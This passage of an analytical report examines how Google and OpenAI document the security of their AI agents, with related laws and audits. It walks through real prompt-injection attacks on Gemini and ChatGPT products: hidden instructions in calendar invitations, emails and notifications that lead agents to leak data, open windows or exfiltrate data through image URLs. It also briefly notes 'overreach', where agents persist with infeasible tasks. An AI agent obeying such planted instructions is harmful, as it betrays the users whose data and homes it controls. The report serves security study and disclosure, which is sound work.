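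Google was still rolling out the classifiers when it published the post in June 2025. The post's only percentage is for Gmail, which blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. This figure doesn't measure Gemini's defenses, because a friendly email with a hidden instruction might not count as any of these. A Google help page also warns Workspace users that they can accidentally trigger an attack by asking Gemini about malicious content someone has shared with them.

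*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains how Google updates these defenses. A central policy engine controls confirmations, link handling and "tool chaining", which presumably means which tools the agent can use in sequence. This is the clearest evidence that Google uses the whitepaper's main mechanism in a real product. But Gavish doesn't list the engine's rules, so customers can't tell whether Gemini would ask before forwarding their email to a stranger.

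When Google learns of a new attack, engineers can quickly change the engine's settings, for instance to block a specific text pattern. Rewording can defeat such a fix, so Google also uses a system called Simula to write variations of the attack. Google retrains its classifiers on some of these variations and keeps others for testing.

The tests simulate attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with a particular defense switched off and then on. The benefit of the defense is the difference between the two attack success rates:

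$$\text{benefit}=\text{ASR}_{\text{off}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{on}}$$

These two rates would help customers because the tests cover the model together with the software around it. But like the 99% recall of OpenAI's Operator monitor, they would mainly reflect attacks the company already knows. Gavish publishes neither rate. He reports that the new process increased synthetic data generation by 75%, but having more test attacks doesn't show how many of them Gemini resists.

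Google's most recent account, which was online in November 2026, is about the agent in Gemini. It describes a user who wants to know why last month's electricity bill was $389. Gemini collects old bills from the user's email, visits the utility company's website and writes a script to compare hourly electricity use with peak prices. It finds that the heat pump has been coming on around 4 p.m., when electricity is expensive.

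By default, Gemini does this work on an isolated virtual computer in Google's cloud. The isolation limits what a bad script can reach, but that computer may hold both a malicious email and the user's bills, so the agent needs other checks. One of these, Policy Guardian, inspects commands, scripts and file changes before they take effect. It uses fixed rules for speed and a language model to vet the agent's commands, much like the whitepaper's combination of rules and model judgment. It can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker, such as a command that is far too broad.

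### Model cards for agents that operate a computer

Google also sells other companies a model for operating a browser, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The model receives a screenshot and proposes a click or some typing, which the developer's software carries out. The *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) is the closest of Google's model cards to a system card for an agent. It covers deliberate misuse (including prompt injection), innocent mistakes, and the release of sensitive or harmful information. It also describes safeguards outside the model, such as a monitor that can block prohibited actions and dangerous websites.

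All the scores in the card measure ability. The model scored 69.0% on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web agents, compared with 61.3% for Operator. Google says one passage contains results from its internal safety evaluations, but the passage lists only risks and mitigations. Google relies on the safety evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model it adapted for computer use. Those evaluations are weak evidence of the new model's resistance to prompt injection, because the published email tests of 2.5 Pro used mostly text, whereas the new model had further training and reads screenshots.

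The card gives more detail on confirmations. Google trained the model to ask for confirmation before high-stakes actions when a developer instructs it to, and Google's terms forbid developers from bypassing required confirmations. But the developer's software carries out the action, so users still depend on the developer to ask for their approval. Google doesn't report how often the model requests confirmation when it should.

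Google's launch announcement, *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025), calls this model card a "System Card". According to the announcement, versions of the model were already running in Project Mariner, an experimental browser agent, and in the Firebase Testing Agent and parts of AI Mode in Search. The card doesn't mention any of these products, so a Mariner user could learn from it how the underlying model might fail, but not which websites Mariner can use or when it must ask the user for permission.

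Google later added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google's *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes special adversarial training and two optional safeguards for businesses. One requires confirmation before sensitive or irreversible actions, and the other stops the task when it detects an injection. Google's developer documentation, *Computer use*, also lists scanning screenshots for hidden instructions as a feature developers must opt into. Two companies could therefore sell agents that use the same model but have very different protection.

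The claims about training are hard to assess. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted in June 2026 that Google had not published research or red-team results to support them.

### Gemini 4 Argon across many products

Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety the same day in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Argon has a 14-page model card and an accompanying 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

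Google published a prompt injection result for Argon. In a summary quoted by the blogger thezvi, Google writes that Argon resisted attacks "in most test scenarios". The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reported that, according to Google, Argon followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases. This is more useful than the unquantified claim Google made for Gemini 3. How reassuring the result is depends on whether the attacks were adaptive.

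Even a very good test of Argon would leave customers with questions about the individual products that use it. Google offers Argon through the Gemini app, AI Mode in Search, its API and Antigravity, a tool for programming with agents. The same prompt injection might cause a wrong answer in one of these products and a deleted file in another.

The model card for an earlier release, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, treats agents similarly. It lists Antigravity and Spark, an agent in the Gemini app, as distribution channels for the model and refers to separate documentation for each. This sensibly avoids repeating the same facts about a model for every product, but it also makes the quality of the product documentation very important.

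The Argon report is most relevant to the remaining risk of severe harm. Google says it can't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the company's thresholds for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it describes the measures it took in response. The report also covers "overreach", which thezvi explains as a model continuing with a task that isn't feasible. This matters to anyone who leaves an agent unsupervised.

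### Which principles apply to which product

Parker cites Google's agent security principles without matching each one to a safeguard in Chrome, but the matches are easy to see. Confirmations keep the user in control, the limits on websites restrict the agent's powers, and a log of each step makes its actions observable. This is good evidence that the principles influenced a real product.

The links are weaker elsewhere. In the 2025 Workspace post, Google mentions SAIF only as an example of its security standards. Google DeepMind called its work against prompt injection a key way of implementing the company's "agentic security principles and guidelines", but it did so in an announcement about models. The policy engine Gavish describes resembles the whitepaper's, but he doesn't say whether it enforces any of the whitepaper's example rules.

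Google published the Computer Use card one day after it announced SAIF 2.0. The card mentions neither SAIF nor the whitepaper, although it refers to Google's AI Principles and its Frontier Safety Framework. A developer can't tell from the card whether the model's monitor is one of the security capabilities that Kotsovinos and Flynn had just announced.

It's even harder to start with the principles and find which products apply them, because the whitepaper doesn't link its policies to any Google agent and Chuvakin names only Agentspace. A customer can be fairly confident that all three principles apply in Chrome, but has much less evidence that they apply in Project Mariner.

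### The search for a Google system card

A search on 4 December 2026 found no Google system card for an agent product. The search relied mainly on Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of more than 50 cards whose latest entry was from 5 November. The index lists cards for music, video and robotics models, but none for Chrome's agent, Spark, Antigravity or Project Mariner. The search didn't cover each product by name, so it may have missed a card that Google published elsewhere.

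Searching for "system card" can also mislead. The AI Agent Index, a third-party catalog of agents on an MIT website, refers readers to a "Gemini 2.5 Pro System Card" for benchmark results, but Google's index lists that document as a model card.

The index lists when Google last updated most of the cards. The date for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use was still 7 October 2025, the day it was released, even though Google had since brought computer use to newer models. Customers can't learn from the old card how the safeguards changed over that time.

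In the table, "described" means that Google explains safeguards without publishing how well they work.

| Google document | Product and configuration | What can go wrong | Measured results | Live safeguards | Remaining risk | Changes after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent whitepaper and SAIF | No | Agents in general | None | Not by product | No | No |
| Gemini injection report | Models only | Data theft | Attack rates for models | Model training | No model is immune | No |
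| Workspace posts | Partly | Injection | None published | Described | Partly | Update process |
| Chrome post | Mostly | Yes | None published | Described | Partly | Plans only |
| Gemini agent post | Partly | Yes | Worked example | Described | Partly | New defenses |
| Computer Use card | Model and developer tool | Yes | Ability only | Described | No | No |
| Argon card and safety report | Model and list of products | For the model | 0.7% injection rate | For the model | Mainly severe harms | Date of card update |

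## Attacks on released products and what the documents had disclosed

Security researchers have used indirect prompt injection to hijack released agents from both Google and OpenAI. For each successful attack, readers can check whether the vendor had named this kind of attack beforehand, told users that the product was exposed, and recorded the fix.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked three assistants built on Gemini: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. They hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When the user asked an ordinary question, such as which meetings were coming up, the assistant also read the hidden instructions. Some instructions took effect only after the user later said something unrelated.

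The team demonstrated 14 scenarios, all on their own accounts. In the milder ones, Gemini produced spam or deleted a calendar event. In the worst, it leaked the user's emails, opened the windows of the user's apartment or streamed video of the user through Zoom. The Zoom attack spread from Gemini to another app on the phone.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risks. Each rating combines their judgment of the worst damage an attack could do (to the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy) with its likelihood, and doesn't measure how often attacks succeeded. Opening a window counts as "severe" because a burglar might climb in. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, one each for the equipment, expertise, opportunity, inside knowledge, preparation time and user cooperation that the attack requires. Higher scores mean an easier attack.

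The researchers also estimated how much a set of defenses would help. One defense would run the assistant with and without the outside data and ask the user to confirm if the results differed. With all the defenses in place, every class of attack gets the same likelihood score:

$$\frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6}\approx 1.17$$

An average from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely", which lowers the risk of opened windows to medium. But the second 1 depends on the attacker needing doctoral-level skill in AI. If an ordinary hacker could do it, that score would become 2, the average would rise to 1.33 and the risk would be high again. The estimate also doesn't apply to Gemini as Google repaired it, because the researchers' proposed defenses only partly overlap with Google's.

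The team reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and published them in August. In a statement printed in their paper, Google says it protected all users before publication. It required confirmation for more actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google also reran the original attacks with many variations, but the statement includes no success rates from those tests.

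### Later attacks on Gemini products

Attacks through calendar invitations worked again within months. In January 2026 the security firm Miggo revealed that an invitation could make Gemini copy a user's private meetings into a new calendar event. When the user asked about their schedule, they saw only a harmless answer. The attacker could read the new event in many companies' calendar setups, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reported that Google confirmed and fixed the flaw.

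The planted text was hard to detect because it looked like a request a user might make. Miggo's head of research said the attack worked despite the changes Google made after the 2025 study, according to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026).

Google's guidance conflicts on whether Gemini should have asked the user first. A new calendar event needs approval under SAIF's stricter rule, but probably not under the whitepaper's. Google doesn't say in its 2025 Workspace post whether creating an event needs confirmation. A customer who had read all three documents couldn't have predicted what Gemini would do.

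Another attack, GeminiJack, targeted Google's business assistant, Gemini Enterprise, and a related product, Vertex AI Search. An employee's routine search could make the assistant gather emails, calendar entries and documents and leak them through the web address of an image. Noma Labs reported the flaw in June 2025 and worked with Google to resolve it by November, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*.

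Researchers at SafeBreach attacked Gemini on Android through notifications. SC Media's *Android Gemini prompt injection flaw patched by Google* explains that they paired a harmless question with a hidden command. A user who said yes to the question could unknowingly approve the command, such as one to send their contacts to an attacker. Google fixed the flaw on its servers in November, three months after SafeBreach reported it. The year was presumably 2025, since *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the attack the following June.

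The notification attack also shows a limit of figures like the 91.0% confirmation rate in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent card. An agent can ask for confirmation every time and still be unsafe if users don't know what they are approving.

### ShadowLeak and ChatGPT's deep research

OpenAI published a system card for deep research in February 2025. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a successful attack on the agent a few months later. The user had connected the agent to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web, and the attacker sent them an email with instructions they couldn't see. When the user asked for research on their inbox, the agent followed those instructions, found an employee's name and address in another email, and sent them to the attacker's server. The user didn't have to click anything, and nothing on the screen revealed the theft.

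Radware claims that the final version of its attack succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. After their first attempts failed, the researchers used what they learned about the agent's behavior to improve the attack, which makes it adaptive.

ShadowLeak is the "active" kind of data theft, which ChatGPT agent resisted in 67% of OpenAI's test cases. It targeted deep research, a different product, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But even a single product could resist most attacks in testing and still fail every time against one carefully refined attack.

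The theft also depended on the software around the model. Radware found no restriction on which web addresses the agent could open directly, although OpenAI did restrict the images that ChatGPT displays. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so an employer's own network defenses couldn't detect the theft. A company deciding whether to connect its email would want to know both facts, but testing the model alone wouldn't reveal them.

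Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. The Record also reported the fix in *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. SecurityWeek reported another attack on ChatGPT, called "ZombieAgent".

### Why these attacks can't rank Google and OpenAI

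| Attack | Product | Reported to vendor | Fixed | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar study | Gemini apps, Google Assistant | 22 February 2025 | Before publication | August 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT deep research | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | September 2025 |
| GeminiJack | Gemini Enterprise, Vertex AI Search | June 2025 | By November 2025 | December 2025 |
| Notifications | Gemini on Android | August, probably 2025 | November, probably 2025 | By June 2026 |
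| Miggo's invitation | Gemini with Google Calendar | Not given | By 19 January 2026 | January 2026 |

Four of these five attacks are on Google products, but this doesn't mean that OpenAI's are safer. The number of known flaws depends on how hard people look for them as well as on how many exist. If researchers find 40% of the 10 flaws in one product and 10% of the 40 flaws in another, the public hears about four in each. Google's rewards for outside researchers probably increase the number of reports about its products, which is good for users.

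The severity of the attacks is also hard to compare. Only Radware gives a success rate, and it has a commercial reason to make the danger look large because it sells protection for AI agents. Nassi and colleagues showed that their attacks were possible, but not how often they would work against the public. None of these accounts shows that criminals used the same methods on real victims.

The cases are much better evidence about disclosure than about security. One attack is enough to show that a document omitted something important about a product, but a few attacks cannot establish how secure the product is overall.

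### What the vendors had said beforehand

Both companies had described the general danger before most of these attacks became public. Google's May 2025 whitepaper described the image method that GeminiJack used. Its June post warned that calendar invitations could carry hidden instructions, seven months before Miggo revealed its attack. OpenAI reported prompt injection tests in Operator's system card in January 2025.

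The calendar study's timeline reflects less well on Google. When the researchers reported their attacks in February 2025, Google had not yet published the whitepaper, the Gemini injection report or the post about Workspace. All three were available to readers of the study in August, but Google had already known about the attacks for months when it published the documents.

The documents did less well at telling users which products were exposed. Google's June post is the most specific, because it names Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app. But it mainly describes defenses. It thanks Nassi, Cohen and Yair for their work but doesn't mention that they had already used Gemini to leak emails and open windows. It also doesn't cover Google Assistant, one of the three products they attacked. According to Nassi and colleagues, the defenses in the post were either ineffective or not yet in place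 during their study.

In the same June post, Google said that Gemini doesn't load images from outside addresses, and concluded that EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that relied on such images, was "not applicable to Gemini". That month, Noma told Google about GeminiJack, an attack that could use an image to leak data from Gemini Enterprise. The two claims don't contradict each other, because the post defined "Gemini" as Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app. But an employer using Gemini Enterprise could easily have missed the definition and assumed that the protection applied to its own staff.

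If Google had tested how Gemini Enterprise checks the links it generates and published the results in a product-specific document, such as a system card, a company could have kept the assistant away from confidential mail until Google fixed the problem. But Google might have mistakenly believed that Gemini Enterprise already blocked these images, and the document would then have contained the same mistake.

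OpenAI's warnings were closer to the product that Radware attacked. In the ChatGPT agent card of 17 July 2025, OpenAI warned that a hijacked agent could send out data from connected services. OpenAI had received Radware's report a month earlier but had not yet fixed the flaw in deep research. A customer comparing the two products could reasonably have inferred that deep research faced a similar danger. But the warning was about ChatGPT agent, so it doesn't show what OpenAI had told users in the deep research card.

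Google and OpenAI could have warned in general terms that a product was vulnerable, then published the details after fixing the flaw. Describing an unpatched flaw in detail would have been irresponsible, since attackers read these documents too.

### Where the fixes are on record

Google's fullest account of its response to the calendar study is in an appendix that it asked the researchers to include in their paper. The appendix is a useful record of the kinds of defense Google added and how it tested them, but a customer checking Google's own documents could miss it. Google also plays down the findings by calling the techniques and scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had demonstrated them on released products and sent Google the videos.

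The example on SAIF's page about agents, in which a calendar invitation opens the user's front door, closely resembles the study. Google doesn't name the affected product, cite the researchers or mention a fix. A reader could think the example is hypothetical, even though Nassi and colleagues had opened real windows through Gemini. Under "real examples" of rogue actions, Google cites an attack on plugins for ChatGPT, a competitor's product.

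In the Workspace post of April 2026, Gavish explains that Google reproduces each newly discovered attack, checks for duplicates and assigns it to a team. Google therefore keeps an internal catalog of the information customers lack, but Gavish doesn't name any of the attacks, including Miggo's, or say when Google fixed them.

Most of the details about GeminiJack come from the researchers and the press. Noma's research lead told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details of its fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reported that Google separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise and changed how both products interact with their retrieval systems. These changes are substantial, and a business that had assessed the products' security before November 2025 would need to know about them.

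OpenAI's record of ShadowLeak is no better on the available evidence. The dates come from Radware, whose timeline mentions no update to a system card. Radware reported in an advisory dated 18 September 2025 that OpenAI had confirmed the flaw. OpenAI has updated its cards for other reasons, such as a new model or new test results, so it could also update them to record an important fix.

Google already has a suitable format for conventional software flaws. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, its service for building agents, describe each flaw and what customers should do. Two from February 2026 also give the affected versions and a severity rating. Google told customers that one of these, about predictable storage folder names, required no action from them, so it doesn't reserve bulletins for problems that customers have to fix themselves. In September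 2026 the page listed four flaws, none of them a prompt injection. GeminiJack could be in the bulletins for another product, but customers who relied on this page wouldn't have learned about it.

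## How outside reviewers and the law treat product-level disclosure

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public information on 30 leading AI agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found only four agent-specific system cards. The main AI transparency laws do little to change this, because they mostly require documents about models.

### How the AI Agent Index chose and coded agents

Staufer and colleagues, who work at MIT, Cambridge and other universities, used AI search tools to list 95 candidate agents. To qualify, an agent had to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, change things outside the chat window and handle many kinds of work. The public had to be able to use it without engineering skills. The agent or its developer also had to be prominent, for example through a high search volume or a company valuation of at least $1 billion. The cutoff was 31 December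 2025.

Three of the Index's 30 agents are Google's: Gemini, Gemini Enterprise and the command-line tool Gemini CLI. Five are OpenAI's: ChatGPT, ChatGPT Agent, the browser ChatGPT Atlas, Codex and Agent Builder. The researchers considered Google's Project Mariner but didn't include it. They didn't list Chrome's agent as a candidate, perhaps because Google had released only a preview, so the Index leaves out the product whose safeguards Google had described in the most detail.

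For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, eight of them about safety. The safety fields cover guardrails, isolation from other systems, the risks the developer evaluated, the developer's own test results, outside testing, ability benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. A second researcher checked every entry. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 227 of all 1,350 fields (17%). The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives 198 instead of 227, but on either count, information was missing far more often for safety fields than for the others.

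The safety fields record what developers disclose, not how safe their agents are. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only one with information in all eight. One of its fields lists an espionage campaign that used AI.

### Which four agents had a card

The four agent-specific cards in the count are for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the same paper, though, Staufer and colleagues say that only two systems, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, have a dedicated card.

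The number depends on how strictly one reads "agent-specific". Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a model that Google sells to developers, not one of the 30 indexed agents, and Google titled its document a model card. For Claude Code, the AI Agent Index cites a section on agent misuse in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is also a model. For Codex, it cites an addendum to an OpenAI system card, which it credits with outside tests of the system's hacking skills by the company Irregular.

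If a system card must cover one released product, including the parts outside the model, OpenAI has one or two (ChatGPT Agent clearly, Codex arguably) and Google has none. Even the more generous count of four is low for a field of 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported on safety more consistently than most other developers.

### Google's and OpenAI's entries field by field

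The table compares the AI Agent Index's entries on OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* and *ChatGPT* with those on Google's *Gemini* and *Gemini Enterprise*. It lists the developer's card wherever the researchers relied on one.

| Safety field | ChatGPT Agent | ChatGPT | Gemini | Gemini Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Its own card | GPT-5 card | Computer Use card | Model Armor, a filter |
| Isolation | Hosted virtual computer | None found | None found | None found |
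| Risks evaluated | Seven areas | GPT-5 card | Gemini 2.5 Pro card | None found |
| Developer's test results | Internal and standard tests | GPT-5 card | Gemini 2.5 Pro card | None found |
| Outside testing | SecureBio | Four named groups | Unnamed outside raters | None found |
| Ability benchmarks | Its own card | GPT-5 card | Gemini 2.5 Pro card | None found |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
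| Known incidents | None found | A flaw in its memory | None found | GeminiJack |

ChatGPT Agent has the best record of the four because OpenAI published a card for it. The entries for ChatGPT and Gemini are more alike, since the researchers had to use documents about the underlying models for both. The record for Gemini Enterprise is nearly empty, although this product can search a company's mail and files. AI Agent Index's *Gemini CLI* falls in between. The researchers found product-specific controls, such as asking permission before running commands, but had to refer readers to model cards for test results.

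Google's general security documents didn't improve its products' results in this comparison. The researchers recorded company-wide frameworks in a separate field outside the safety category. For ChatGPT Agent, they listed the Preparedness Framework, and for Gemini, they listed Google's responsible AI principles and the Gemini app's policy guidelines. None of the three Google entries mentions SAIF or the agent security whitepaper, so the researchers didn't treat either as evidence about a product.

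The reviewers were less strict about models. They were told to assess the agent itself and not to count tests of a model alone as tests of an agent unless the developer had put them in context. Yet several fields for Gemini and ChatGPT contain model tests. These entries can make the products look better documented than they are, which is a reason to prefer the count of agent-specific cards to the number of filled fields.

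The entries also have gaps when checked against the original documents. For Gemini's guardrails, the researchers cited the Computer Use card, which describes a different product, and missed Google's June 2025 post about Workspace and the Gemini app, so Google looks less open than it was. They also listed no known incidents for Gemini, which makes Google's record look better than it was, since Nassi and colleagues had published their calendar attacks in August 2025. For ChatGPT Agent, they named only SecureBio as an outside tester, but OpenAI's card also describes work by the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI.

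Staufer and colleagues contacted the developers on 12 December 2025 and gave them until 11 January 2026 to correct such mistakes. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 23% of the companies had responded by publication, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They kept the correspondence confidential, so it's unclear whether Google or OpenAI checked its entries.

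Staufer and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They ran no experiments, read documentation only in English and Mandarin, and could have missed tests that developers keep private. "None found" therefore means that they found no public evidence of a safeguard, though one may still exist. This matters a lot for anyone ranking products by security, but less for a customer deciding what to trust, because the customer can't base that decision on private tests.

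The researchers conclude that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators. Staufer told Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying language model. The researchers recommend agent-specific system cards and suggest that voluntary reporting may not be enough.

### Audits of companies and reviews of single cards

In June 2026, the AI Agent Index still presented its 2025 edition on its home page, and there was no newer edition to compare. Other audits assess different things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) ranked OpenAI second among AI companies, ahead of Google DeepMind. It credited OpenAI with, among other things, publishing its whistleblowing policy, giving more detail on outside model evaluations and answering the institute's survey thoroughly. A company can do all of that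 without explaining when its email agent asks for confirmation, so the ranking is weak evidence about any one product.

A published system card helps outsiders review a product quickly. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* appeared about a week after the launch, and its author had used the card to add the agent to a reference site on dangerous capabilities. But the site covers severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a customer worried about hostile emails would still have had to study the prompt injection results on their own.

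### What California, New York and the EU require

Lawmakers have made some disclosure compulsory, mostly for the developers of powerful models.

| Rules | Subject of the document | What triggers a new one | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A frontier model | A new or "substantially modified" model | The report, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | A frontier model | Probably the same as in California | The report |
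| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model | A new model; developers must also keep documents current | A summary of the training data |
| EU code of practice | A model with systemic risk | A new model or a material change, which can include new tools | A summary, if needed |

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a developer must publish a transparency report on its website when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must be online by the time of deployment, according to DLA Piper (2025).

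Every frontier developer must publish basic facts that, according to ZwillGen, include the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive information. A developer can include all of this in a system card or model card instead of writing a separate report.

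According to Goodwin, SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. A prompt injection that stole $500 from each victim would have to affect more than two million people to reach the $1 billion threshold. The law could therefore require companies to discuss cyberattacks on power stations at length without requiring them to address the theft of users' email.

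Large developers must also publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year. If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. The framework covers the developer's approach to all its frontier models, so in scope it resembles Google's company-wide documents more than a product's system card.

Some information goes only to the state. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, though an attack like ShadowLeak, which stole personal details from an inbox, would probably be too small to qualify.

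New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers replaced much of its text with text from California's law, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version covers the same models as California's. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the threshold as more than $10^{26}$ computing operations in training. Connecting a finished model to someone's inbox adds no training computation, so the threshold doesn't distinguish a chatbot from an agent built on the same model.

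New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a transparency report with the same kind of basic facts that California requires, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which draws on law firms' analyses. The deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, shorter than California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use that power to clarify which changes to a model require a new report.

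Steptoe calls the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models the closest existing parallel to California's law. These models can perform many different tasks, and developers can build them into many products. The provider of such a model must write technical documentation, keep it current, and give it to the authorities on request. Companies that build products on the model receive separate information about its abilities and limits. A travel company using Gemini for a booking agent would be entitled to that information, but its customers would not. The main document the provider must publish is a summary of the content used for training, which is useful to authors concerned about copyright but not to people concerned about the security of their email.

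The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for providers to show they comply with the act. Google and OpenAI both signed it in 2025. For the most powerful models, which the act treats as posing systemic risk, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. They must update the report if they have good reason to think a change has materially undermined their case for accepting those risks. The code's examples of such changes include giving a model additional tools and changing how it fits into AI systems, so the code comes closer to covering products than either state law does. However, signatories publish a summarized version of the report only if it's necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks.

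The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, and these apply to products. Its most demanding documentation duties apply to high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire. An assistant that sorts email usually wouldn't count as high-risk.

### An existing model gets a browser and an inbox

Suppose a large developer releases a frontier model in a chatbot and publishes everything these rules require. Six months later, without retraining the model, it puts it into a new assistant that can browse the web and read and send the user's email.

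In California, the developer probably doesn't have to publish a new report. The assistant is a new product, but the model inside it isn't new, and it's hard to call an unchanged model "substantially modified". A lawyer could argue that the tools change the model's abilities enough to make the combination a modified version. This argument has some chance because the statute doesn't define the phrase, but the ordinary meaning of the words is against it. The answer is probably the same in New York, unless the state's regulator adopts a broader rule.

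In the EU, a signatory of the code might have to update its report to the AI Office if the new tools undermine its earlier case that the systemic risks were acceptable. An assistant that could spread an attack to millions of inboxes would be more likely to require an update than one that only drafts replies. The public might see only a summary of the updated report, or nothing.

So none of these laws clearly requires a new public document about the assistant.

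The case for a new report is stronger if the developer also trains the model to operate a browser, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. If that training is a substantial modification, California requires the developer to publish a report, and New York probably will from 2027. The report's basic facts could fit on a page, and its risk summary would cover catastrophic risks. The developer could meet the requirement without saying whether the assistant asks before sending an email or how often a hidden instruction gets past its filters.

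Voluntary promises don't fill the gap in product-level disclosure. In 2023 Google and OpenAI promised the White House they would publish reports on significant new public model releases, but that promise wouldn't cover an old model in a new product. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) describes Google's 2024 Seoul summit pledge as covering model capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, along with transparency about risk assessments. Even model documentation could be late under these promises. Google DeepMind told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that model cards were "forthcoming", and a week later it still hadn't published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

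## The case for and against treating the whitepapers as a substitute

Google has no system card for its agents, but if it builds them from the same parts, a good account of those parts might be enough. Google doesn't seem to have argued this publicly, so the argument below is a reconstruction.

1. Google's agents share models and defenses.
2. Their main security risks are therefore the same.
3. One detailed account of these risks informs readers better than many short product reports.
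4. Separate cards would therefore add little.

The closest published statement is in *Blueprints of Trust*, by five authors from the software company Red Hat. The paper lists Google among the developers that use other formats "to convey similar data" to a system card's. The Google formats it refers to are model cards and safety guides for developers, not the agent security whitepaper. Google makes a more modest claim in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which describes model cards as providing "essential information on Gemini models", such as known limitations and safety performance.

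### How much Google's agents share

Google's agents share models, and Google explains the defenses of two products together in its June 2025 post on prompt injection. This makes sense where the products use the same defense. If Google retrains a shared classifier to recognize a new attack, every product that uses it benefits, and one explanation can cover them all.

Google's defenses vary more between products than its models do. Chrome has the User Alignment Critic and the agent in Gemini has Policy Guardian, while companies that build on Google's computer use model have to turn on some protections themselves. The GeminiJack vulnerability could leak data from Gemini Enterprise through an external image, although Google had already blocked such images in two other Gemini products.

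### The same model can carry different risks

Google's own experiments weaken the claim that products with shared parts have the same risks. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the TAP attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 with a calendar tool, compared with 53.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash with an email tool. Someone who saw only the email result would have badly underestimated the risk to a calendar assistant.

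The harm from a successful attack varies too. Díaz and colleagues write that the potential impact of a rogue action "scales directly with the agent's authorized capabilities and tool access". Similarly, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent with read-only access in an isolated test environment as a different "risk object" from the same agent with access to live systems.

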